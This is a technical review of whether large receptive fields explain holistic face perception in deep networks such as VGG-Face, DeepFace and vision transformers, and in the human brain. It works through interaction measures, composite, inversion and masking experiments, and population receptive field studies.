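Simonyan and Zisserman changed the processing in an object-recognition network while holding the receptive field constant. They replaced each pair of successive 3 × 3 layers with one 5 × 5 layer, which has the same 5 × 5 field but applies ReLU once instead of twice. The error rate of the network's top prediction was 7% higher. A shortage of weights doesn't explain the difference, because if every layer has C channels, a 5 × 5 layer has 25C² weights and a pair of 3 × 3 layers has 18C².

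They also added three layers of 1 × 1 filters, which recombine the channels at one position without enlarging the receptive field. This improved accuracy, and using 3 × 3 filters in the added layers improved it further. So for objects, extra processing helps even when the field stays the same, and a larger field helps as well.

Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison for faces in *DeepFace*, using a network they built at Facebook. They trained it on photographs of 4,030 people, then trained shorter versions without some of the early layers. All the versions kept the two fully connected layers at the top, so their top units always got input from the whole face.

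| Layers removed | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7% |
| One convolutional layer | 11.2% |
| Two locally connected layers | 12.6% |
| All three | 13.5% |

Input from the whole face was not enough for the best accuracy. This comparison is less well controlled than the one for objects, because removing early layers also shrinks the receptive fields of the units that feed the fully connected layers.

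The patch networks of Ozturk and colleagues avoid that problem. RRFNet with 28 × 28 pixel fields was about two percentage points more accurate than a BagNet with 33 × 33 pixel fields when both used 100-layer designs and the same training photographs. With 50-layer designs and a smaller training set, the gap was wider, at 90.10% to 86.42%. The likely reason is how each network keeps its fields small. A BagNet replaces many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so few of its layers combine neighbouring positions. RRFNet applies ordinary 3 × 3 filters throughout each patch, so it presumably extracts more information from each field.

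### Input from the whole face is not holistic integration

If the weights and constants make the difference, they could make a unit either integrate the face or just add up its parts. A simpler version of the earlier example with the actress's eyes and mouth shows how similar the two can be. Let e be 1 if the actress's eyes are in the picture and 0 otherwise, and let m be the same for her mouth. An additive unit computes ReLU(e + m), and a pair unit computes ReLU(e + m − 1).

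| Picture | e | m | Additive unit | Pair unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her eyes and mouth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Her eyes only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Her mouth only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To measure integration, take the effect of adding her eyes when her mouth is present, R(both) − R(mouth), and subtract the effect of adding them when it is absent, R(eyes) − R(neither). The result is the interaction:

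I = R(both) − R(eyes) − R(mouth) + R(neither)

For the additive unit, I = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and for the pair unit, I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Only the pair unit integrates holistically, although both units have the same receptive field, give the same weight to each part, and differ only in the constant. Both respond most strongly to the actress's whole face, so both could pass the ANOVA and count as single-identity units.

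More generally, a unit that computes ReLU(e + m + b) has an interaction of 0 if b is at least 0 or at most −2, and a maximum interaction of 1 when b = −1. ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, so it produces an interaction only if the sum is negative for some of the four pictures and positive for others. This condition is probably common in face networks, since on average 75% of the activations in DeepFace's topmost layers were exactly zero.

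The sign of the interaction also matters. A unit that computes max(e, m), as max-pooling does, has an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. It meets the definition of holistic integration because the effect of the eyes depends on the mouth. But either part alone produces the full response, which is hardly what most people mean by seeing a face as a whole. A positive interaction, where each part adds more when the other is present, is closer to that idea.

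Real faces have more than two parts, and the interaction between two of them can depend on the rest. A unit might add 1 for each of ten visible parts, subtract 5 and apply ReLU. On a complete face it gives 5. Without the eyes or without the mouth it gives 4, and without both it gives 3, so the interaction is zero. If only four of the other eight parts are visible, the same four responses are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction is 1. Measurements on heavily masked faces could therefore show integration that is absent when the network recognises an ordinary photograph.

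Sun and colleagues found that covering part of a face changed the size of the activations in DeepID2+ but left the pattern of active and inactive units stable. If the mouth is covered, the additive unit drops from 2 to 1 and stays active, while the pair unit switches off. So most units in DeepID2+ probably don't depend on any one part as the pair unit does. They could still resemble the ten-part unit, which would stay active if a hand or a pair of sunglasses hid a few parts.

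A fully connected unit can also be insensitive to most of the face. According to the course notes, any convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero. Training could therefore leave an FC6 unit with weights near zero everywhere except at one of the 49 positions in Pool5. If that position were a corner, the unit would depend on 512 of its 25,088 inputs, which cover a square of 122 × 122 pixels, or 30% of the photograph. Its receptive field, calculated from the network's layout, would still be the whole photograph.

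One could easily check this by adding up each FC6 unit's squared weights at each position, which would give a 7 × 7 map of where the unit's input mainly comes from. Chen and colleagues used much the same measure on a layer of their face network and found that the layer had learned to weight some positions much more heavily than others.

Even if an FC6 unit integrates the eyes and mouth, the integration may have happened before FC6. Many Pool5 outputs already depend on both the eyes and the mouth, so earlier layers could have integrated them. Within FC6, only the ReLU can create an interaction between inputs, because a weighted sum creates none.

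### How different networks combine the whole image

DeepFace relies more than VGG-Face on its fully connected layers to combine distant parts of the face. The input is 152 × 152 pixels, and a unit in the last layer before the fully connected ones receives input from only a 74 × 74 region, or 24% of the image. The next layer, F7, is therefore the first in which a unit can draw on the whole face. Taigman and colleagues wrote that fully connected layers can capture correlations between distant parts, such as the position and shape of the eyes and those of the mouth, but the paper does not test whether individual units do so. F7 could also add up evidence from the eyes and mouth separately.

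Many later networks average each channel over all positions before the output layer. Write x_cp for the activation of channel c at position p, P for the number of positions, and w_c for an output unit's weight on channel c. The output unit then computes

Σ_c w_c (1/P) Σ_p x_cp = (1/P) Σ_p (Σ_c w_c x_cp)

The right-hand side is an average of scores, one for each position. The output unit's receptive field is the whole picture, but averaging creates no interaction between positions. If the eyes affect what the mouth contributes, an earlier layer must have combined them in a unit whose receptive field covers both.

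Averaging also gives every position the same weight, which is why Chen and colleagues replaced it with learned weights. The designers of *MobiFace* (2018) used a fully connected layer instead, for the same reason. According to *MixFaceNets* (2021), earlier work had found that face networks are more accurate with either of these than with averaging. If k_cp is the learned weight for channel c at position p, the step that Chen and colleagues used computes

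G_c = Σ_p k_cp x_cp

Chen and colleagues calculated that a global depthwise convolution would add 62,720 weights to a common mobile network, while a fully connected layer with 128 outputs would add about 8 million.

In MobileFaceNet, Chen and colleagues replaced averaging with learned weights. No ReLU follows this step, and the last layer after it is also just a weighted sum, so these final steps combine information from the whole face without creating any interaction between its parts. MobileFaceNet still reached 99.55% on Labelled Faces in the Wild, a higher score than VGG-Face. The improvement over averaging must therefore come from something other than interactions in the new layer. The simplest explanation is that the new layer gives useful positions more weight.

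Vision transformers combine the whole image much earlier. A transformer divides the picture into patches and describes each patch q by a list of numbers, v_q. In each layer, an operation called self-attention gives patch p a new description:

Σ_q α_pq v_q

The weights α_pq sum to one for each patch p, and the network calculates them from the contents of the patches. Information can therefore pass between any two patches in the first layer, so receptive fields cover the whole image almost from the start. Interactions can also arise in that layer, because if the contents of the mouth patch increase its weight, less weight is left for the eye patch.

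But attention in a transformer does not have to combine patches selectively. Hardly any information moves between patches if each one puts nearly all its weight on itself, and attention just averages the patches if each one weights them all equally.

The one transformer in Ozturk and colleagues' comparison, KP-RPE, averaged 94.51% on the seven benchmarks, while a convolutional network trained on the same photographs averaged 95.09%. KP-RPE was the most accurate network on CPLFW (95.40%), where the two photographs in a pair may show the face from different angles. That result might be due to the separate model it uses to locate points on the face. One transformer is too few to judge the design, but receptive fields that cover the whole image in the first layer don't seem to guarantee better recognition.

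| Design | How it combines the whole image | Can that step create interactions between distant parts? |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face and DeepFace | A weight for every input to every unit, then ReLU | Yes |
| Averaging before the output layer | The same weight at every position | No |
| MobileFaceNet | A weight for each channel and position, no ReLU | No |
| Vision transformer | Weights calculated from the picture itself | Yes |

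### How much local evidence can achieve

Networks with restricted receptive fields can recognise many objects without interactions between distant parts. In a BagNet, a linear classifier gives each small patch a score for every class, and the network averages these scores. Brendel and Bethge note that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would. Their BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. With patches of only 17 × 17 pixels, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring for 80.5% of photographs, about the same as for AlexNet.

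Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks integrate distant parts of an image. They masked patches one at a time and recorded how much the evidence for a class fell each time. Then they masked the same patches together and compared the joint fall with the sum of the separate ones. With two patches, say the eyes and the mouth, the separate falls add up to

[R(both) − R(mouth)] + [R(both) − R(eyes)]

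and the joint fall is R(both) − R(neither). Subtracting the joint fall from the sum gives R(both) − R(eyes) − R(mouth) + R(neither), which is the interaction.

Few interactions were found in VGG-16 between parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart. VGG-16 was trained on objects, but it has the same layout as VGG-Face, including the three fully connected layers. In a face that fills the photograph, the eyes and mouth are more than 30 pixels apart. This finding is the most direct evidence in this report that fully connected layers can receive input from a whole image without integrating much of it.

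The result may not carry over to VGG-Face, since recognising people could require more integration than recognising objects. The test also measured the evidence for whole classes, so interactions in individual hidden units could have cancelled out. Brendel and Bethge correlated the fall in evidence from masking patches together with the total fall from masking them separately, which can miss some interactions. If masking the patches together always reduced the evidence by exactly half that total, the correlation would be perfect despite a large interaction. Deeper networks showed more interactions than VGG-16.

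A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Brendel and Bethge turned photographs into textures that roughly preserved local features but scrambled their arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, whereas people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise.

For faces, the clearest test is a method that Ozturk and colleagues tried before RRFNet. They used their single-patch networks to calculate the similarity S_i between the patches at position i in two photographs, then added up the similarities:

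S = Σ_i w_i S_i

The weights w_i came from a logistic regression on the training photographs. Changing one patch does not change the contribution of the others, so the interaction between separate patches is exactly zero.

| Input | Average of seven benchmarks | Hadrian (varied facial hair) | CPLFW (varied angles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face, one network | 95.09% | 93.70% | 94.50% |
| 56 × 56 patches | 95.18% | 95.65% | 93.70% |
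| 28 × 28 patches | 93.12% | 93.60% | 90.32% |
| Both patch sizes | 95.51% | 96.87% | 93.65% |

Adding up the larger patches worked as well on average as processing the whole face. It worked better on Hadrian, where a new beard can change the lower patches without affecting what the upper ones contribute. The 28 × 28 patches, which allow much less integration of neighbouring features, did noticeably worse, especially on CPLFW.

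Misalignment explains the loss better than a lack of integration does. When a head turns, the nose may move into a different patch, and the method then compares a nose with a cheek. RRFNet avoids this problem by comparing all pairs of patches (33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs for the smaller patch size). Matching features that had moved recovered most of the accuracy lost with small patches, and raised accuracy on CPLFW to about 94.6%, level with the whole-face network. Among pairs of photographs of the same person in CPLFW, a patch's closest match was in the same position only 23.6% of the time, compared with 49.6% in Hadrian.

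High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of holistic integration in VGG-Face and other networks. Better evidence requires varying the eyes and mouth independently across pictures and measuring how their effects on the units' responses interact.

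## Do face-trained networks combine face parts holistically?

Networks trained on faces show several of the effects that psychologists use to detect holistic perception in people. Receptive fields can't explain these effects, because networks with the same layout but different training don't show them. Holistic integration may not explain them either, since a network that only adds up face parts could produce most of them.

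### Composite faces in three networks

In *Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns*, Akbari and Dobs (2025) looked for the composite effect in three versions of VGG-16: one trained to recognise 1,714 people, one trained to recognise 423 kinds of object, and one untrained. They also tested 29 people, who saw two composite pictures in quick succession and judged whether the top halves were the same. The bottom halves influenced this judgement more when aligned with the top halves than when misaligned. This effect was about as large for abstract line patterns as for faces.

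The networks had no such judgement to make, so Akbari and Dobs compared their activations instead. If two pictures produce the lists of activations a and b in a layer, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 if the two patterns are the same apart from their overall strength. In the classic composite task, the two pictures have the same top half and different bottom halves. The index for each layer is then

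index = cos(misaligned pair) − cos(aligned pair)

A positive index means that the same top half leads to less similar activations when the different bottom halves are aligned with it.

| Network | Faces | Line patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on faces | Effect, strongest in later layers | Effect, in earlier layers |
| Trained on objects | No effect | Effect |
| Untrained | No effect | No effect |

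Turning the pictures upside down disrupted the effect for faces but not for line patterns. Receptive fields are the same in all three networks and don't change when a picture is turned upside down, so the differences must come from the trained weights.

However, a layer that only adds up the two halves can also have a positive index. Suppose the top half contributes (1, 0, 0) to the activations of three units, one bottom half contributes (0, 1, 0) and the other (0, 0, 1). The aligned composites produce (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a similarity of 0.5. Suppose also that misaligned bottom halves activate the units only half as strongly, because the network learned from faces with the mouth in the middle. The misaligned composites produce (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5), with a similarity of 0.8. The index is 0.3, although the top half contributes the same amount in all four composites.

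This explanation would also fit the other results for faces. Upside-down mouths may activate the units weakly wherever they are, and a network trained on objects is unlikely to respond more to mouths in one place than another. It would fit the late peak too, because moving a half-face mostly shifts its activations in a convolutional layer, whereas fully connected layers weight each position separately. Preliminary results in *Distinct Holistic Processing Mechanisms for Faces and Line Patterns in DNNs* (Akbari and Dobs) placed the face effect in the "later classifier layers".

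A simple control would be to show the bottom halves alone in both positions. If moving them weakens their activations enough to account for the index, the index is not evidence of integration.

The effect may also depend more on what the task requires than on faces. Zeng (2025) trained networks on stimuli other than faces and found holistic effects only when the networks had to use the fine spatial arrangement of the parts. Telling people apart may require this too, since all faces have the same parts in roughly the same places.

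### Changing only the nose

A vision transformer keeps a separate representation of each patch of an image, so one can change a single part of a face and see how the representations of the rest change. Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *Leveraging Vision Transformers to Propose a Context-Dependent Computational Mechanism*, did this with a transformer trained to recognise faces. In photographs of nine people, they widened each nose in five steps, keeping the whole change within one patch. For comparison, they added random noise to the nose or scrambled its pixels, by amounts that altered the patch's initial representation as much as the widening did.

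The wider noses greatly reduced the network's confidence that the photograph showed the original person. By the third step, it classified nearly all the pictures as someone else. Noise and scrambling had much less effect.

Saha and colleagues then tested how much of this came from the nose patch itself. They replayed the activations recorded for the altered picture, restoring the original description of the nose patch at each stage. The network's summary of the face therefore received the old nose, along with eyes and a mouth whose descriptions the new nose had already influenced. Confidence still fell almost as much. Summed over the five steps, it was 1.60 for the widened nose and 1.81 with the original nose patch restored, compared with 3.44 and 3.47 for random noise. Nearly all of the effect on identity therefore came through the other patches.

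This shows that information about the nose reaches the other patches, but not that the network integrates it with them. Because self-attention adds up the descriptions of different patches, the description of the eyes might become

v_eyes + 0.2 v_nose

The eye patch then contains a weak copy of the nose. Restoring the original nose patch leaves such copies in place, so the identity can still shift even if the nose's effect doesn't depend on the eyes. A test to rule this out would have to vary the eyes too and check whether the same change of nose shifts identity by a different amount.

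In a follow-up, *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) found that the nose's influence on other patches was enough to shift identity in face-trained transformers but not in object-trained ones. The shift was much smaller for upside-down faces. As with the composites, receptive fields cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of transformer, because every patch in both has access to the whole picture. The comparison is less informative about integration, though, because object-trained models may separate people so poorly that there is little identity to shift, even if their patches influence one another.

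Transformers also differ in how much they use the whole image. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on labelled objects mostly refined each part locally, for example by slightly sharpening its representation of an eye. DINOv2, which was trained without labels, gradually added information from the rest of the object.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks can recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts. Each pair of pictures used the same 16 patches, arranged in one order to show, say, a wolf and in another to show an elephant. A network scored only if it recognised both pictures, which would happen about 1% of the time by chance. Two transformers with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs (76.35%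 and 74.96%) scored 23.61% and 77.78% on the pairs. BagNet, which has small receptive fields, scored near chance. Large receptive fields therefore seem to be necessary but not sufficient for this task.

Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches could exchange information in DINOv2. Letting each patch attend only to patches within two steps greatly reduced the model's score, while blocking attention to those nearby patches made little difference. Applying the same restriction to a face-trained transformer would show whether it relies on links between distant parts, such as the eyes and the mouth, to recognise people.

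### Upside-down faces

When Wang and colleagues turned their 500 celebrity photographs upside down, VGG-Face's accuracy at distinguishing the celebrities stayed about the same in the early and middle layers and fell only in the later ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that people's difficulty with upside-down faces may also arise late in visual processing.

A late loss would be expected if later layers integrate the parts of upright faces, but it would also occur without integration. Suppose one unit detects upright eyes, another detects upright mouths, and the network adds their activations. Neither unit responds much to an upside-down face, so accuracy falls, even though the eyes never affect the mouth unit's contribution. Early layers would be less affected because edges and patches of colour are similar in upright and upside-down faces.

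The effect also depends on experience. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, it appeared once networks had trained on about 100 faces. With about 1,000 or more, it was larger for faces of the race the networks had trained on than for faces of another race. This could be because the networks learned to integrate the parts of familiar faces, or because their detectors for individual parts became more specialised.

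Findings conflict on whether a network must be trained on faces to show an inversion effect. Saha and colleagues measured how far upright and upside-down photographs were from each person's average upright photograph in a network's feature space. Four face-trained models showed an inversion effect and three others did not. Zhao and colleagues, however, found an inversion effect in networks trained on objects, and it was only slightly smaller than in people. Most of these networks had no such effect for objects. The methods differ, though. Zhao and colleagues retrained the last layer, which may bring out differences that direct distances between pictures miss. If object training is enough, an inversion effect doesn't show that a network has learned a special way of combining face parts.

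The Thatcher effect is a better test in one respect. A Thatcherised face has its eyes and mouth turned upside down while the rest stays upright. It looks grotesque, but much less so when the whole picture is turned over. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* measures this in each layer as

(d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

where d is the distance between the activations for the normal and the Thatcherised face. Both distances compare upright eyes with upside-down ones, so a detector that responds to upright eyes anywhere in the picture would give an index of zero. A detector that responds to them only near the top of the picture could still give a positive index. The Thatcher test therefore controls for the orientation of the parts, but not for their position.

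### Moving, swapping and masking parts

Another approach is to change the spacing between face parts without changing the parts themselves. Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, edited photographs of 48 women by moving the eyes closer together or further apart, moving the mouth up or down, or replacing the eyes or mouth with another woman's. In two face-trained networks with very different designs, changing the spacing altered the description of the face more than replacing the eyes or mouth did.

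The spacing edits had also changed more of the picture, so Strehle and colleagues made the same comparison with raw pixels. The difference between two edited pictures was about as large in the networks' descriptions as in the pixels when parts were swapped, but larger in the descriptions when spacing was changed. The networks had therefore amplified the spacing differences rather than just passing them on.

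A unit can be sensitive to the spacing of face parts without integrating them, however. If it responds to a mouth at a certain height, it will respond less when the mouth moves, wherever the nose is. Moving the nose and mouth together would distinguish position from spacing, because it would change the response of a unit that depends on the mouth's position but not of one that depends on the distance between the two parts.

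Other results suggest that face-trained networks make limited use of geometry. Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, found that networks trained on face photographs could hardly recognise faces from geometry alone, whereas networks trained on textureless faces readily recognised textured ones. Face-trained networks may register geometry but rely mainly on texture and colour, which would be consistent with both this finding and the results on spacing. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, report that networks cope less well than people with two-tone Mooney faces and faces with light and dark reversed.

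Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, came closest to measuring an interaction between parts. They trained a 101-layer network on three sets of 512 people, then masked parts of the test photographs. Average accuracy was 86.5% on whole faces. Masking the eyebrows reduced it by 43.0 percentage points, the eyes by 30.1, the mouth by 20.3 and the nose by 14.5. If parts contribute independently to accuracy, masking two should reduce it by the sum of their separate effects.

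| Parts masked | Sum of the separate falls (points) | Fall when masked together (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes and mouth | 50.4 | 65.4 |
| Eyebrows and mouth | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Eyebrows and nose | 57.5 | 60.5 |
| Eyes and nose | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| Mouth and nose | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| Eyebrows and eyes | 73.1 | 54.5 |

The figure of 65.4 is the average of the results for the three sets; the paper's own average, 63.0, doesn't match them.

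Zhang and colleagues take the larger joint falls as evidence of holistic processing. But if masking both the eyes and the mouth causes a larger fall than the two separate falls combined, each part matters less while the other is visible, which is a negative interaction by the measure in the previous section. Only the eyebrows and eyes clearly show a positive interaction, and Zhang and colleagues treat this pair as the exception. They point out that, of the photographs the network got wrong without the eyes, it also got 79.1% wrong without the eyebrows.

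Accuracy is also a poor measure of how parts combine, because each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a whole face provides 6 units of evidence, including 2 from the eyes and 2 from the mouth, and the network needs 3 to name the person. Masking either part leaves 4 units, so accuracy doesn't change. Masking both leaves 2, so accuracy falls by 100 points, even though the evidence from the parts is only added together. If the network needed 5 units instead, masking either part would cause an error, and the joint fall would be smaller than the sum of the separate falls. Both patterns in the table could therefore come from a network without integration. Measuring the activation of the correct output unit before softmax would avoid this problem.

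### Training with only part of the face in focus

If identity selectivity required detailed information from the whole face, a network that saw only one part clearly should develop few identity-selective units. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A critical period for developing face recognition* using foveated photographs, which are sharp in one area and blurred elsewhere. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, to recognise 50 people.

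They also switched some networks to ordinary photographs partway through training, either within the first 30 passes through the training set or later. The table gives the share of identity-selective units in the top convolutional layer.

| Sharp area in training | No switch | Early switch | Late switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 87.5% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Eyes | 78.9% | 84.2% | 79.1% |
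| Forehead | 72.8% | 81.9% | 76.3% |

The late switch had little effect because the training steps had become smaller by then. Restoring larger steps allowed a network trained on photographs with a sharp mouth to resume learning.

The networks all had the same layout, so differences in receptive field can't explain why the share of identity-selective units ranged from 72.8% to 87.5%. The variation came from differences in their training data. The results also show that most units can become identity-selective without detailed input from the whole face.

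They do not show that local information is enough, because a blurred face still contains the general shape and position of its parts. The eye-trained network used some of this information. In maps of which areas contributed to its answers, the eyes accounted for 43% and the mouth for 20%, compared with 34% and 31% in the network trained on whole faces. Ozturk and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because their networks received only a small patch.

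The percentages also don't show whether the units integrate what they receive. Blurring most of the face removes information that could help distinguish people, so fewer units would pass the ANOVA whether they add up the parts or integrate them. The lenient threshold makes the percentages even harder to interpret, because a unit can become much less selective and still pass.

### Covering part of the face

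DeepID2+ stayed accurate when part of the face was covered, although a network that relies on integration might be expected to fail. Sun and colleagues trained it only on photographs without added coverings, then tested it on partly covered faces from Labelled Faces in the Wild. With 40% of the face covered, its accuracy remained above 90%, while that of a system based on hand-designed texture features fell below 70%. Its accuracy dropped quickly only when more than half the face was covered, which hid the eyes. A combination of 25 networks still reached 88.2% when only the forehead and hair were visible.

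Sun and colleagues suggest that units in higher layers are less sensitive to local changes because they capture global features. This may be right if "global" means that a unit draws on many parts of the face. But as the previous section explained, the stable pattern of active and inactive units in DeepID2+ is evidence against units that switch off when one part is missing, not against weaker forms of integration.

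DeepID2+ also allows a comparison between layers with the same receptive field. It has a fully connected layer attached to each of its four convolutional layers, and units in all four fully connected layers can draw on the whole face. The one attached to the first convolutional layer performed poorly on covered faces, much like the texture features, while the other three performed well. Robustness to covering therefore depends on the processing before the fully connected layer rather than on how much of the face its units can draw on.

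### Testing the identity-selective units themselves

Almost all of these experiments measure whole layers, patches or the network's final answer. None measures whether the units that pass the identity test are the ones that integrate face parts. A layer could show a composite effect because of units that are not identity-selective, while its identity-selective units only add up the parts.

Three studies are partial exceptions. Wang and colleagues tested upside-down faces on the identity-selective units alone and found that these units accounted for most of the remaining accuracy, but the classifier used them as a group. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* measures the inversion effect in a network's two most face-selective channels, which do not necessarily distinguish one person from another. The closest precedent is *A specialized face-processing model inspired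 by the organization of monkey face patches*, which reports inversion and composite effects in the last layer of a hand-built model. The inversion effect was weak or absent in an earlier layer. However, the last layer was designed to represent identity, unlike the hidden layers of VGG-Face.

One could combine the two kinds of test in VGG-Face as follows:

1. Select identity-selective units in FC6 using half of each person's photographs, and keep the other half for the test.
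2. For each unit, take the person it responds to most strongly and make four kinds of composite, joining her top half or a stranger's to her bottom half or a stranger's. The two halves should always come from different photographs, so that every composite has a seam.
3. Show the composites aligned, misaligned and upside down, and calculate the interaction between the halves for each unit. Dividing it by the difference between the unit's responses to her whole face and to the stranger's gives the share of the preference that depends on having both halves.
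4. Repeat this for non-selective units in FC6 that are about as active, using the person each responds to most.

The share is 0 for a unit that adds up evidence from the two halves and 1 for a unit that responds only when both are hers. If integration helps to explain identity selectivity, the selective units should have larger shares than the others, and their shares should fall when the halves are misaligned. Receptive field size could not explain such a difference, because every FC6 unit receives input from the whole photograph. If the selective units had shares near 0, their preferences would come from adding up evidence from the two halves, even if the layer as a whole showed a composite effect.

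A lesion could then test whether the composite effect in FC7 depends on the FC6 units that integrate. One would switch off the FC6 units with the largest shares and, in a separate run, the same number of equally active units with small shares, recalculating Akbari and Dobs's index in FC7 each time. If the index fell much more in the first run, the effect would depend on the units that integrate.

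## Do large receptive fields explain holistic face perception in the brain?

In a network, a large receptive field lets a unit combine distant parts of a face but does not make it do so. For the brain, however, some neuroscientists propose that people perceive faces as wholes because the neurons involved have receptive fields large enough to take in several features at once. If they are right, large receptive fields produce holistic perception, so the two are not rival explanations.

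### Receptive fields in a brain scanner

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains many thousands of neurons, so researchers can't measure the receptive field of a single one. Instead, they estimate the voxel's population receptive field (pRF), the area of the visual field where a picture changes the voxel's response. A person looks steadily at a central point while pictures appear in different places, and a program finds the field that best predicts the responses. A common model is

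response = g × [Σ s(x, y) exp(−((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²) / 2σ²)]ⁿ

where s is 1 at points the picture covers and 0 elsewhere, (x₀, y₀) is the centre of the field, σ is its spread and g is the strength of the response. The exponent n is usually below 1, so doubling the input less than doubles the response. For a tiny spot at distance d from the centre, the response is proportional to exp(−nd²/2σ²). This is a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ/√n, which researchers report as the size of the pRF.

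This model doesn't make face parts reinforce one another. If n is 1, the model only adds up its input. If n is 0.5 and the eyes and mouth each contribute 1, the response to both is √2, or about 1.4, and the interaction is 1.4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −0.6. A large pRF therefore shows that a voxel collects input from a wide area, but not that it integrates the input holistically. The voxel might even contain neurons with small fields in many places.

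A pRF also differs from the receptive fields calculated for VGG-Face, which depend only on the network's layout. Researchers estimate a pRF from responses, so it is closer to an effective receptive field and can change with the picture even if the wiring stays the same.

### Smaller fields for upside-down faces

*"Where" in the brain enables "who"* (Poltoratski et al., 2021) mapped pRFs in 12 people using upright and upside-down faces. The faces appeared at 25 positions while the participants did a letter task at the centre of the screen. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, pRFs did not differ significantly between upright and upside-down faces. In two face-selective regions of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, pRFs were smaller for upside-down faces and centred lower in the visual field.

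If these fields limit recognition, upside-down faces should be easier to recognise where the fields cover them best. Poltoratski and colleagues calculated from the scans that the best position was 0.67° left of the centre of gaze and 0.79° below it. A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. They then tested the same people outside the scanner, and nine kept their eyes still enough to be included.

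Upright faces were easiest to recognise at the centre, and performance fell by similar amounts at the lower left and the upper right. Upside-down faces were at least as easy to recognise at the lower left as at the centre, but much harder at the upper right. At the lower left, the inversion effect was no longer statistically significant.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the scans predicted the position in advance. With nine people, though, there could still be an inversion effect at the lower left that didn't reach significance. People did no better with upright faces at the lower left than at the upper right, so the result isn't explained by the general lower-visual-field advantage in face recognition that *Face-selective brain regions share the visual-field anisotropies of early visual cortex* describes.

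The apparent shift in the fields may instead come from plotting responses by the position of the whole face. Suppose a neuron responds to a mouth at one fixed spot. To put its mouth there, an upright face must be centred above the spot and an upside-down face below it. The neuron's field would then seem to move down when the face is turned over, although the spot has not moved.

*Spatially-specific feature tuning drives response properties of macaque IT cortex* (2024) reports preliminary evidence for this kind of explanation. Face cells in monkeys showed a similar vertical shift, which a model based on the positions of the eyes and mouth could explain. Poltoratski and colleagues had also considered feature positions, but found that these could not fully account for the changes in their human data, particularly in size and strength. The reduction in size is therefore harder to explain by feature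 positions than the shift is.

### Large templates, not just large fields

Tan and Poggio (2014), in *Neural tuning size is a key factor underlying holistic face processing*, used a computer model to test whether tuning size alone could produce holistic effects. The model's lower layers detect edges. The next layer compares the picture with stored templates, which are patches of the lower layers' responses to training faces. The final layer keeps each template's best match anywhere in the picture.

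Tan and Poggio changed only the share of a face that each template covered, which they call tuning size. A face took up 17 × 22 grid positions. Large templates covered 12 × 12 positions (about 39% of the face), medium ones covered 8 × 8 (about 17%), and small ones covered 4 × 4 (about 4%), roughly the size of an eye or a nose.

With large templates, the model made more mistakes about matching top halves of faces when the bottom halves were aligned, as people do. It did not show this composite effect with small templates, even though the 1,000 small templates together covered the whole face. Large templates also produced a larger inversion effect, even when Tan and Poggio compared only 100 of them with 1,000 small ones. They increased the whole-part effect too, which is the advantage in recognising a feature within a face rather than on its own.

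However, tuning size differs from receptive field size. The final layer searches the whole picture for each template, so all its units have the whole picture as their receptive field. Units with small templates produced no composite effect despite their large receptive fields. The effect depended on whether a unit compared the picture with several face parts in their proper arrangement.

How the model makes this comparison probably matters too. Models of this type usually score a match as exp(−d²), where d² adds up the mismatches across the template. A wrong mouth therefore reduces the effect of the right eyes, as it does in the classifier that Wang and colleagues used. Tan and Poggio acknowledge that their model is highly nonlinear and that nonlinear interactions between parts may also be important. Their results support an account in which neurons are tuned to combinations of parts, and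 a large receptive field is necessary but not sufficient for that tuning.

### The dispute over prosopagnosia

People with developmental prosopagnosia have severe, lifelong difficulty recognising faces, despite normal low-level vision and no brain damage. If holistic perception requires large receptive fields, unusually small fields could explain the condition. In *Reduced spatial integration in the ventral visual cortex underlies face recognition deficits*, Witthoft and colleagues (2016) reported that pRFs in face-selective regions averaged 1.0° in seven people with prosopagnosia and 3.4° in 15 controls. Across both groups, people with larger fields were better at recognising faces.

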